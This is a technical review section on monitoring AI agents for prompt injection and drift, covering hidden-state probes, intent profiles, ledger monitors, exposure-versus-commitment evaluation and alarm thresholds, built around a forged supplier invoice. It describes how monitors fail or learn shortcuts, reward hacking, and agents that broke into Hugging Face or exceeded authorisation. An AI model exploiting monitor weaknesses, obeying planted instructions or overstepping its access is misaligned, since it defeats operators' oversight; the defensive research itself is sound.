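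High scores on ordinary test data can also be misleading. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that read the agent's hidden state just after it receives a tool result. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read planted text with other moments in the same attacked runs. A simple classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

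Kale and Vishwanath then paired each attack with a clean twin, which was the same moment of the same task without the planted text. In familiar applications, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. TaskTracker keeps the conversation the same between its two readings, which should prevent position from serving as a clue, but Kale and Vishwanath didn't test it.

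Even the improved probe flagged 33% of harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. A supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account is the same kind of instruction, so it could also cause a false alarm.

Later evidence better supports TaskTracker's added prompt. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that asking the model to classify the input just before its internal state is read improved detection of unfamiliar attacks by up to about 4 AUROC points. Meaningless class names worked as well as "malicious" and "benign".

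### Comparing the agent with a lasting role

A user's request is a narrow standard for checking whether an agent is on task. It doesn't cover what the agent must never do, and it may itself be improper. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) uses the agent's role as the standard instead. Its monitors read only text, so they also work with hosted models.

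A language model first writes an Intent Profile from three sources: the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, policy outranks role and role outranks configuration. The profile states the agent's purpose, the work it may do, the conditions on each tool, the limits on data and the prohibited behaviour. The user's request is deliberately not a source, because the monitor has to judge it too. If C(aₜ, contextₜ, P) is 1 when the action at step t fits profile P and 0 when it doesn't, then

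drift(τ, P) holds if C(aₜ, contextₜ, P) = 0 for at least one step t.

An agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it has not drifted by this definition. Nobody can calculate C exactly, so a second language model estimates it.

Copty and colleagues tested a detector that classifies an interaction before the agent acts. They used 887 synthetic cases for 35 agents, divided into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse and attacks. When the detector was given the agent's original policies and configuration, its average F1 over the four classes was 45%, only two points higher than with no information about the agent. When it was given a profile that organised the information in those documents, the average was 79%. For innocent requests outside the role, F1 rose from 8% to 76%. The profile added no new information, so organising it seems to matter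 a great deal, at least for the one classifier model tested. Language models wrote and vetted the cases, and real company policies are probably messier.

A second detector analyzes finished runs. It was tested on 10,536 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, in which about 24% of the attacks succeeded. Only successful attacks counted as positives. The table compares the detector with AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that uses the user's request as its reference. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5.

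| What the monitor has besides the run | AUROC | Successful attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | about 9% |
| User's request as reference (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 | 91.2% | about 1% |
| Raw agent configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | about 13% |
| Nothing | 0.843 | 70.1% | about 11% |

The profile gives the best ranking, but at this threshold AlignmentCheck catches nearly as many attacks with far fewer false alarms. Its AUROC is lower, apparently because the attacks it misses get some of the lowest scores. AgentDojo also suits AlignmentCheck, because every user request in it is legitimate. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary work. Because this detector needs the finished run, it can't prevent a payment during the run.

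For the accounts agent, the result depends on what the firm's profile says. A profile that permits "maintaining supplier records" would allow the change at turn 3, but one that requires a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank would make the same step a violation. The firm could also require the phone call through an ordinary rule on the tool that edits records. The profile is more useful for requests nobody thought to write a rule about.

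### Recording facts before judging them

Text monitors have difficulty with long tasks, because the relevant facts may be tens of thousands of tokens apart. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Paranoid Monitors*, using transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends. They lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant searches and inserted four kinds of violation: paying an address with one wrong letter, paying the wrong person for a named role, splitting a prohibited transfer into three smaller ones, and spending from a budget the user had excluded.

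The standard monitor read the whole transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted the average score for harmless transcripts from the average for matched harmful ones and called the result the suspicion gap. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank to almost nothing in transcripts above 50,000 tokens, because the monitor gave harmless ones high scores too.

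Their alternative works in two stages. One model reads everything and, without judging it, extracts the relevant facts into a short ledger. Another model sees only the ledger and scores it against safety rules. For the accounts agent, the ledger might read:

| Turn | Recorded fact |
|---|---|
| 2 | Invoice from Northfield Paper gives a new account number |
| 3 | Agent enters that number in the supplier record; no other source checked |
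| 9 | Agent pays Northfield Paper £1,840 |

The judge doesn't have to find two important lines among five turns of other invoices. In the experiment, the ledger kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens.

Some of that improvement probably comes from better instructions. The first stage had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what to extract. The standard monitor had one general prompt, which also advised that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious in themselves. The test doesn't show how a ledger would do with a violation its designers hadn't anticipated. A gap between averages also doesn't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

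Neutral extraction also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess 80% to 100% of the transcripts with split payments, apparently because it interpreted the task as a request to help with money laundering, but it didn't refuse when the task was to parse a log. However, neutral wording sometimes left the judge without enough context to recognise the split payments as a violation. The ledger also helped the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, very little with the harder cases.

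### Loops, reversals and early commitment

Agents also stray from their tasks without an attacker, and several studies look for signs of this in hidden states. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a probe on Google's small model Gemma 4 E4B to detect when the model's reasoning loops, drifts off the subject or gets stuck. The probe averages the layer-28 hidden states of the last ten tokens of each step. If its score exceeds 0.55, the system adds guidance to the model's context.

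The probe's best AUROC was 0.840, from only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. Gemma supplied the labels, so the probe learned to predict Gemma's ratings of its own work. A second round of data collection produced three degraded examples, too few to calculate a valid AUROC. The companion's effects on quality varied widely between tasks, with a large improvement on the liar paradox and a decline on the ship of Theseus. Khan and Khan call the work a feasibility study. It used reasoning puzzles and design questions, without tools.

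*Goal-Drift Probes* reports much stronger results for an agent doing household tasks in a text simulation. Its probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, which fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 on separately collected runs. But like AgentForesight, they predict task failure, not harm.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, an August paper, use the agent's own path as the reference. They record one hidden state per turn and calculate the movement vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. Temporal curvature is the cosine of the angle between two successive movements:

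κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖).

A κ of 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and −1 means it has reversed. If the state moves by (1, 0) and then by (−0.6, 0.8), κ is −0.6. The second measure, the variance slope β, shows whether the states visited are spreading out or bunching together as the run continues. On average, failed runs turned back more sharply and spread out less. The differences in average κ were small, from 0.03 to 0.15, and the difference in β could have been due to chance in both sets of airline tasks.

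Liang and colleagues then used the measures to decide when an agent should reason at length before acting. The table shows average results for two Qwen models on airline and retail customer-service tasks.

| When the agent reasons at length | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Every turn | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then when κ is low | 39.4% |
| First two turns, then when β is high | 38.1% |

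The paper's headline improvement, from 24.1% to 39.6%, uses the better of the two triggers in each setting. Reasoning at every turn already gives about 11 of those 15 points. The variance trigger also fires when β is high, although β was lower in failed runs, and it does almost as well as the curvature trigger. There was no comparison with extra reasoning at random turns, so the benefit may not depend much on recognising which runs are going wrong.

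Other runs of the same task can serve as the reference too. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 research questions ten times each, using search tools. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the runs' hidden states at the fourth step. When the hidden states were more similar, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), which suggests that the agent had settled on an approach.

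Runs that find the same documents naturally have similar hidden states, and the similarity of the retrieved text predicted stability better (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta accounted for that text, the hidden states added no significant information. The relationship also disappeared on hard questions. Settling had little to do with correctness. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those it consistently got wrong, and the two groups overlapped too much to tell apart.

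Using three partial runs, the method predicted how variable the full set of runs would be, with an AUROC of 0.81. That could help decide which questions need more searching. Repeated runs suit an agent that only looks things up, but a firm can't have its accounts agent make the same payment three times to see whether the runs agree, unless the trial runs use simulated tools.

### Coherent agents that do harm

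Legitimate work often departs from the reference, which coherence checks treat as a sign of trouble. The accounts agent might find a duplicate invoice and write to the supplier instead of paying, or the user might tell it halfway through to hold all large payments. DRIFT's fixed plans had the same difficulty with unplanned but useful steps. Updating the reference after each message from the user accounts for the new instruction but not the duplicate invoice. Hidden states also change direction during normal work. In most of Liang and colleagues' settings the typical κ was negative, so even when an agent is doing well, its hidden state tends to turn back between turns.

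The opposite error, passing an agent that is doing harm, is more dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to the tasks they had been set, and they pursued that aim for days. Comparing them with their earlier turns would have shown that they were consistent, and comparing them with the task might have shown that they were working hard on it. A role profile that confined them to the test environment would have shown that they had gone outside their role, although ordinary network restrictions can set the same limit. If an agent has a harmful aim from the first turn, its earlier turns are useless as a reference.

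Coherence checks can detect harm that involves no action. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave investment agents a goal and then pressured them to follow a competing one. All the agents drifted to some extent, though a strongly worded goal reduced the effect. They also measured drift through inaction, in which an agent fails to sell shares that no longer serve its goal. An action-level control has no action to examine in that case, but a monitor that compares the portfolio with the goal could detect the drift.

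Finding out why an agent drifted is harder still. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used three language models to judge why agents had exceeded their authorisation in 600 runs. Agreement between the three judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.085, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An operator shouldn't put much trust in an automatic judgement of whether a deviation was a mistake, a shortcut or a change of aim.

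### Memory and handoffs

A reference is only useful if the attacker hasn't changed it. TaskTracker subtracts one reading from another, so if the software loads the agent's memory together with the user's task, an instruction planted in that memory affects both readings and may largely cancel out. The first reading should therefore exclude memory, and the monitor should treat stored notes like any other outside text. Copty and colleagues treat memory as untrusted and keep the profile out of the attacker's reach.

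This still wouldn't help with next month's payment to Northfield, because the agent would use the stored account number as its task and role require. A ledger kept from the earlier session could reveal the problem if it recorded where the number came from.

Handoffs between agents cause a similar problem. Suppose the firm uses one agent to read invoices and another to make payments. The second agent receives the task "pay Northfield Paper £1,840" and carries it out faithfully. Copty and colleagues cite *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) for evidence that an agent can also inherit drift from another agent's trajectory. When that happens, the history it receives is a poor reference.

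An agent can damage the shared task by keeping strictly to its own role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that keeps rejecting its search agents' answers, causing a task that could have succeeded to fail. Checking each agent only against its own assignment would miss this. The monitor also needs the user's original request and, for the payment agent, a record showing that the account number came from an unverified invoice.

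## Whether an early alarm predicts a harmful action

An alarm at turn 3 is useful as a forecast only if it helps the firm tell whether the accounts agent will obey the note. Several of the monitors described so far, including DART and TaskTracker, mainly detect the planted text itself. Agents ignore many of the planted instructions they read, so a monitor can detect every attack early and still predict poorly which runs will end in harm.

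### Runs in which the agent ignored the attack

In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Rishabh Sinha separates exposure from commitment by recording what an agent does after it reads an attack. The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo. Each task appears once without an attack and once with each of six planted instructions, such as one to send an email or delete a file, for a total of 40 clean runs and 240 attacked ones.

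Each planted instruction has a set of tools that would serve the attacker, and a run is labelled unsafe if the agent's first call names one of them. This rule labelled 141 attacked runs unsafe and 99 safe. It misses attacks that change only the arguments of a tool the task already needs, so it would label Northfield's payment safe.

Each run has three recorded steps and the call comes at the third, so an alarm can come at most two steps early. These steps span roughly one turn of the agent's work, so the warning is much shorter than the six turns the accounts firm would get from an alarm at turn 3.

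Sinha first trained monitors in the usual way, to separate unsafe runs from the rest. One is a probe that compares the hidden state with the average state of each class. Another is a classifier that reads descriptions of the hidden states written by a natural language autoencoder. The table shows how many runs each monitor flagged before the call.

| Type of run | Probe | Autoencoder descriptions |
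|---|---|---|
| Attacked, agent obeyed | 141 of 141 | 136 of 141 |
| Attacked, agent stayed safe | 99 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| Clean | 18 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The probe's catch rate is 100%, but only 141 of its 258 alarms, about 55%, came before harm. Half of all runs ended in harm, so an alarm hardly changed the odds of harm. Among attacked runs, an alarm didn't change the odds at all, because the probe flagged every one. The agent obeyed the attack in 59% of these runs, and also in 59% of the attacked runs flagged using the autoencoder descriptions.

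A better threshold could prevent false alarms on clean runs, because the probe scored every clean run below every attacked run that stayed safe. But the probe detects whether an agent has been exposed to an attack, so no threshold can make it predict whether the agent will obey.

### Measuring exposure and commitment separately

Stratified evaluation calculates separate AUROCs for exposure and commitment. Sinha measures exposure by comparing attacked runs that stayed safe with clean runs. Sinha measures commitment by comparing attacked runs in which the agent obeyed with those in which it didn't, using only the steps before the call.

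The usual AUROC mixes the two. If w is the share of harmless runs that contained an attack, then

A_pooled = w · A_attacked + (1 − w) · A_clean,

where A_attacked compares unsafe runs with attacked runs that stayed safe, and A_clean compares them with clean runs. Take a monitor that detects attacks perfectly but can only guess whether the agent will obey, so that A_attacked is 0.5 and A_clean is 1. In Sinha's data w is 99/139, or 0.71, and the monitor's pooled AUROC is 0.64. If the test had 990 clean runs instead of 40, w would be 1/11 and the same monitor would score 0.95. Adding easy clean runs to a benchmark can therefore make a monitor look like a good forecaster of harm.

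| Monitor, trained in the usual way | Pooled AUROC | Exposure | Commitment, before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.736 | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| Autoencoder descriptions | 0.950 | 0.817 | 0.556 |

The descriptions have a much higher pooled score, but that score includes the step at which the agent makes its call. On attacked runs alone, their AUROC is 0.934 with that step and 0.556 without it, so most of their apparent predictive power reflected a decision the agent had already made.

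Sinha then applied the same separation to the training data, using only attacked runs so that the probe could not rely on signs of exposure. A logistic probe trained this way had a commitment AUROC of 0.853, or 0.795 on average when no user task appeared in both the training and test data. The hidden states did contain information about whether the agent would obey, but training on the usual data had produced a probe that detected exposure instead.

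With its threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe runs, the retrained probe also flagged 34% of the attacked runs that stayed safe. About 79% of its alarms on attacked runs would then precede harm, up from 59%. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained probe raises alarms on clean runs.

The text of the agent's context carried the same information. A classifier that counts the words in that context, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 0.855, or 0.780 with separate user tasks, so a firm without white-box access could have done about as well. The autoencoder descriptions reached only 0.570 after retraining, and 0.704 when the classifier had three descriptions of each state. Asking Qwen directly also worked less well than training a classifier on the words. Qwen detected almost perfectly that its context contained an attack, with an AUROC of 0.985, but scored only 0.615 when predicting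 whether it would obey.

### Other models and other attacks

Two more small models show that the usual training can produce different kinds of monitor.

| Model | Exposure, usual training | Commitment, usual training | Commitment, attacked runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

The Mistral probe tended to give lower scores to attacked runs that stayed safe than to clean runs. Of its harmless training runs, 89% contained attacks, so exposure to an attack was a poor predictor of harm. But the mix of runs can't fully explain the lower scores, because the share for OLMo was 87% and its probe detected both exposure and commitment. A developer would have to test a probe for both to know what it detects.

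The commitment signal also weakens in new settings. When Sinha tested the retrained Qwen probe on four other styles of attack, its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.572, and it was 0.684 on travel tasks. The simpler probe based on class averages scored higher, at 0.756 and 0.837. However, Sinha chose the simpler probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, and the two test sets together contain only 48 unsafe runs.

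In AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks, Qwen made no unsafe call in 249 attacked runs. An exposure detector could have correctly flagged all 249, but none of its alarms would have been followed by an unsafe call.

### When a warning of exposure is enough

Exposure alarms are useful when the response takes little effort and does little damage to a run that would have stayed safe. The accounts firm, for example, can phone Northfield about its note without knowing whether the agent would have obeyed it. The alarms are also evidence of an attacker, so even if the agent ignores a forged invoice, the firm has reason to check other invoices from the same sender.

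In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 on cases whose task family, attack and standing instructions were all absent from training. The paper's defence uses the probe's score. When the score is high, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about the risk of injection, and the model continues from there.

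On difficult AgentDojo settings, this defence lowered the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. It doesn't have to predict whether an agent will obey the attack, because an agent that would have ignored it only reads an unnecessary reminder.

Stopping the task sacrifices more useful work. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *BASIS*, using single prompts in which a developer's instruction precedes untrusted text. While classifying the sentiment of a text, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections with one of the weaker instructions and all 500 with each of the two strongest. A filter that rejects every prompt containing an injection would therefore refuse much work that the model could have done safely.

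BASIS uses one probe to detect an injection and another, trained only on attacked prompts, to predict whether it will succeed. It rejects a prompt only if both scores are high. The probes read the model's attention weights. For each attention head, a component that produces one set of these weights, they use the ratio

ρ = S_instruction / (S_instruction + S_data),

where the two sums are the attention that the last token pays to the developer's instruction and to the untrusted text. With the weaker instruction, needless rejections fell from all 322 prompts to about 40, while 8 of the 178 successful attacks got through.

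The detection probe used about ten heads and the prediction probe used 100 to 300, with little overlap between the two sets. This supports Sinha's view that exposure and commitment are separate signals, but Qin and colleagues did not test tool calls or long tasks.

### Shortcuts that fail in new settings

A nearly perfect score doesn't prove that a probe detects malicious instructions, let alone that it predicts harmful actions. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates websites from screenshots. They added a banner containing a malicious instruction to some of the screenshots, and a probe separated these from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, keeping the banner's position, font and colour, and the AUROC was still 0.998. When they compared the malicious banners with the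 gibberish ones, the AUROC was 0.489, about what random guessing would give.

The probe had apparently learned to detect a banner with text on it. This is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label in its training data. The probe may also have detected some of the text's meaning, since it tended to rank malicious banners above harmless instructions (AUROC 0.718). That figure is uncertain because the test included only 20 attacked screenshots.

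Probes that rely on shortcuts can fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious chat prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two other datasets. When the researchers made malicious prompts harmless but kept their structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb, the probes still flagged most of them. Rewording these harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing restored most of the lost accuracy. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

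The language models classified more than 96% of prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly, so the models could make the distinction that the probes missed. The threshold may explain part of the collapse. If every score is lower on a new dataset, a probe with a fixed threshold can miss nearly all the malicious prompts while still ranking them above harmless ones.

Other results are less extreme. *Prompted to Discriminate* cites a drop of 8 to 16 AUROC points when classifiers are tested on datasets they were not trained on, and TACIT's macro-F1 fell by about 20 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings narrowed as the training set grew, so more varied data helps, at least for detecting exposure.

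Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents, tried to detect misbehaviour that no attacker had caused. The researchers gave the same prompts to a normal model and a copy trained to misbehave, and used the difference between their hidden states as a direction. The direction separated the two models perfectly on examples left out of the calculation.

The direction then gave no warning in two other settings. In one, the researchers forced the normal model to begin its answer with bad medical, legal or security advice. In the other, they pressured it to misbehave during an agent task. The direction failed because it tracked which of the two models was running, and both settings used the normal model.

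Zenity Labs also trained a probe to predict whether a model would continue a harmful answer that the researchers had started for it, or correct itself. The best probe was about five percentage points more accurate than always guessing "correct itself", which was right about 76% of the time. The researchers could identify whether the question was medical, legal or about security from the same hidden states with an AUROC of 0.999. In five of the six pairings of these subjects, a probe trained on one gave no useful prediction on the other. The company concludes that a monitor needs training data from the specific agent it will protect. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Sinha's transfer results also support it.

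A model that developers optimise against a monitor may also learn to keep the monitor's score low.

### Deciding which states to call dangerous

Training a monitor to predict harm requires examples of dangerous states, and researchers label them in quite different ways. Dong and colleagues label exposure at each turn. Bhandari and Lingthep check each tool call against a reference answer. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads only the log of a run, has a separate class for injections that failed. Four of the labels used in this field would treat the Northfield case as follows:

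| What counts as dangerous | Result in the Northfield case |
|---|---|
| The latest tool result contains an injection (Dong and colleagues) | Dangerous just before turn 3, then safe again when the agent opens other documents |
| The agent's call names a tool from the attacker's set (Sinha) | Turn 3 is dangerous if the set includes record updates; the payment is safe |
| The call differs from the reference answer (Bhandari and Lingthep) | The record update is wrong; the payment is correct |
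| The whole run ends in harm (TRACES) | The run is unsafe, with no indication of which step made it so |

None of these labels marks the five turns in which the forged account number sits in the supplier record as a distinct dangerous period.

Labelling is harder still when the same state can lead to either outcome. A model's hidden states depend only on its context, so any probe gives two runs the same score for as long as their contexts match. Zenity Labs demonstrated this with two transcripts that had identical hidden states for their first 12,704 tokens, until a later message caused only one of them to escalate. Random sampling can also make identical runs diverge. Sinha's experiment avoided this by always taking the model's most likely next token.

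It makes sense to label an agent's state with a probability of harm and set a limit on that probability, as ProbGuard does. A firm could estimate the probability by restarting the agent many times from the same point with simulated tools and counting how often it causes harm. If the true probability were 0.3, about 80 restarts would give an estimate within 0.1 of it, with 95% confidence. The estimate would hold only for events that the simulation can produce.

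Repeated runs of the same task provide a less demanding test. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study failure rather than harm. In its example, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run with its task's failure rate, without examining the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs but only 0.5 within either task, because all runs of a task get the same score.

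Real predictors had the same weakness. Early in a run, probes on two models' hidden states had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. A rebuilt version of the method from *Automata from Agent Traces* had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete runs, close to the published result, but only 0.507 within tasks after one turn. Prediction improved later in the run and was easier for weak agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

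Measuring progress as a fraction of the finished run can also make early warning look better than it is. The rebuilt method scored 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of input. The 25% mark depends on the run's final length, which is unknown while the run is in progress, and predicting from that length alone scored 0.614. TRACES uses fractional marks in its main measure of early warning, so its figures may be somewhat too high.

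A similar flaw probably doesn't explain Sinha's commitment result, even if some planted instructions work better than others. Knowing only which instruction a run contained would give an AUROC of at most 0.63, while the retrained probe scored 0.81 to 0.95 on instructions left out of its training. Each combination of task and instruction ran only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe could tell apart two runs of the same attacked task.

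The danger of a state also depends on what the agent can do next. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. They trained versions of a Qwen model on different proportions of reward-hacking examples, then had them play a text game set in a household, with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. A monitor checked each version's hidden states for signs of reward hacking.

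| Reward-hacking share of training | Average monitor score | Actions that exploited the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated. Wilhelm and Kao therefore treat the score as a sign of a general tendency and estimate

P(risky action at step t + 1 | zₜ, cₜ),

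where zₜ holds the internal signals and cₜ describes the situation, including the previous type of action and, where known, whether an opportunity to cheat is available. For a broad class of bad actions, adding the model's uncertainty and this context raised the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.667. For explicit cheating it didn't help: the monitor's score alone reached 0.769, and all the information together 0.756.

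By this definition, the firm can make a state less dangerous without changing anything inside the model. If the firm withdraws the accounts agent's permission to edit bank details once the agent opens an outside invoice, the hidden state at turn 3 may be the same, but the agent can no longer save the attacker's account number.

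## Setting thresholds, responding to alarms and running monitors in practice

A firm needs an alarm policy before it can use any of these monitors. The policy sets the score that raises an alarm, the stretch of work over which alarms are counted, and the response. Even a monitor that ranks harmful runs well above harmless ones may not support a usable policy, mainly because harm is rare and agents take many steps.

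### Rare harm and long sessions

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 of an agent's sessions is harmful, and a monitor catches every one with a false-alarm rate of 12%, which was DART's average on MT-AgentRisk. In 100,000 sessions, the monitor flags all 100 harmful ones and 11,988 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 100 of its 12,088 alarms are right, or about 0.8%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

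where π is the share of sessions that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.1%.

That 12% is a rate per session. A monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in each session. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

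Real steps aren't independent, because the same harmless document may stay in the agent's context for hours. The false-alarm rate per session could be as low as 0.1% if the false alarms all fall in the same few sessions, or as high as 50% if no session has more than one. A firm therefore can't calculate its rate per session from the rate per step, and has to measure it on whole sessions.

### What an alarm policy has to specify

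Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists eight things that developers should fix before they test a monitor. The accounts firm might fill in the list like this:

| Item | Entry for the accounts agent |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent pays an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed |
| Observability | A rival monitor may read all the text in the agent's context so far |
| Identity | Invoices from one supplier never appear in both the training and the test data |
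| Timing | Just before each call that edits a record or makes a payment |
| Unit | One monthly invoice run |
| Comparator | A text classifier that reads the same context |
| Calibration | Harmless past runs, kept out of training, set the threshold |
| Cost | Computing, delay, staff time and payments held by mistake |

To set the threshold, Gao takes a number of harmless units, gives each one its highest score, and starts with the threshold at the highest of these. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all harmless units would score above it. In that case, every one of the m calibration units must have come from the remaining units, and the chance of this is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that chance to 5% requires

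m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

A 5% false-alarm budget therefore requires 59 independent harmless units, and a 10% budget requires 29. The 0.1% budget, at which half the alarms would be correct, requires 2,995. With more units than the minimum, the threshold can be lower. With 100 units, for example, it can be set at the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget.

The accounts agent does one invoice run a month, so collecting 59 runs would take almost five years. The firm could count single invoices instead, but invoices in the same run share a context, so they aren't independent. The firm would probably need runs from other firms or from a simulation. The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the ones used for calibration.

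### High AUROC without a usable alarm

Gao applied this procedure to four prediction tasks. In the AgentDojo task, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each attacked case ten times. The monitor read the agent's hidden states just after the planted instruction arrived and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. A case counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm on any harmful attempt, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. The table shows results for monitors that used only hidden states.

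| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injection, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| The same, average over all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
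| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

The fourth monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. This can happen when some harmless sessions score higher than the harmful ones. Suppose 90 of 100 harmless sessions score 0.1, the other ten score 0.9, and every harmful session scores 0.8. Each harmful session outscores 90% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful sessions also flags the ten harmless sessions that score 0.9. That is 10% of the harmless sessions, so a firm with a 5% budget has to set the threshold too high to catch any harmful session.

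The last-token monitor failed differently. It raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (19%), although Gao had set its threshold for at most 10%. If the calibration and test cases had been alike, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. Both sets used the same agent model and differed only in the users' tasks. Gao set no threshold for the web agent because it had only 23 harmless task templates for calibration, too few even for a 10% false-alarm limit.

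Ten attempts per case is a severe test, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. The AgentDojo test also had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, a monitor that read text caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% budget with no false alarms, compared with 2 of 38 in the full test. This later analysis is too small to establish a catch rate, but it shows how much the result depends on whether one attempt or all ten are counted.

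Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can also lead to a worse policy. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the catch rate.

### Matching the response to the alarm

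How many false alarms a firm can tolerate depends on what each alarm sets off.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Weakness when the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | The harmful action goes ahead |
| Remind the agent | Extra text and sometimes a needless refusal | The agent may ignore the reminder |
| Ask a costlier monitor | Computing and a short delay | It may miss the same attacks |
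| Pause for a person | Staff time and a longer delay | A tired reviewer may approve the action |
| Stop the task | Unfinished work | Earlier changes remain until someone reverses them |

An alarm that is right only 0.8% of the time can still be worth acting on. Suppose phoning a supplier costs the accounts firm £10 in staff time and always exposes a forged account number. For a £1,840 payment, the call is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is right is above about 0.5% (£10 ÷ £1,840). If the response were to abandon the month's invoice run at a cost of £500, that chance would have to exceed about 27%.

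The calculation leaves out fatigue. After hundreds of calls to honest suppliers, staff may become careless about them, as people did with approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment.

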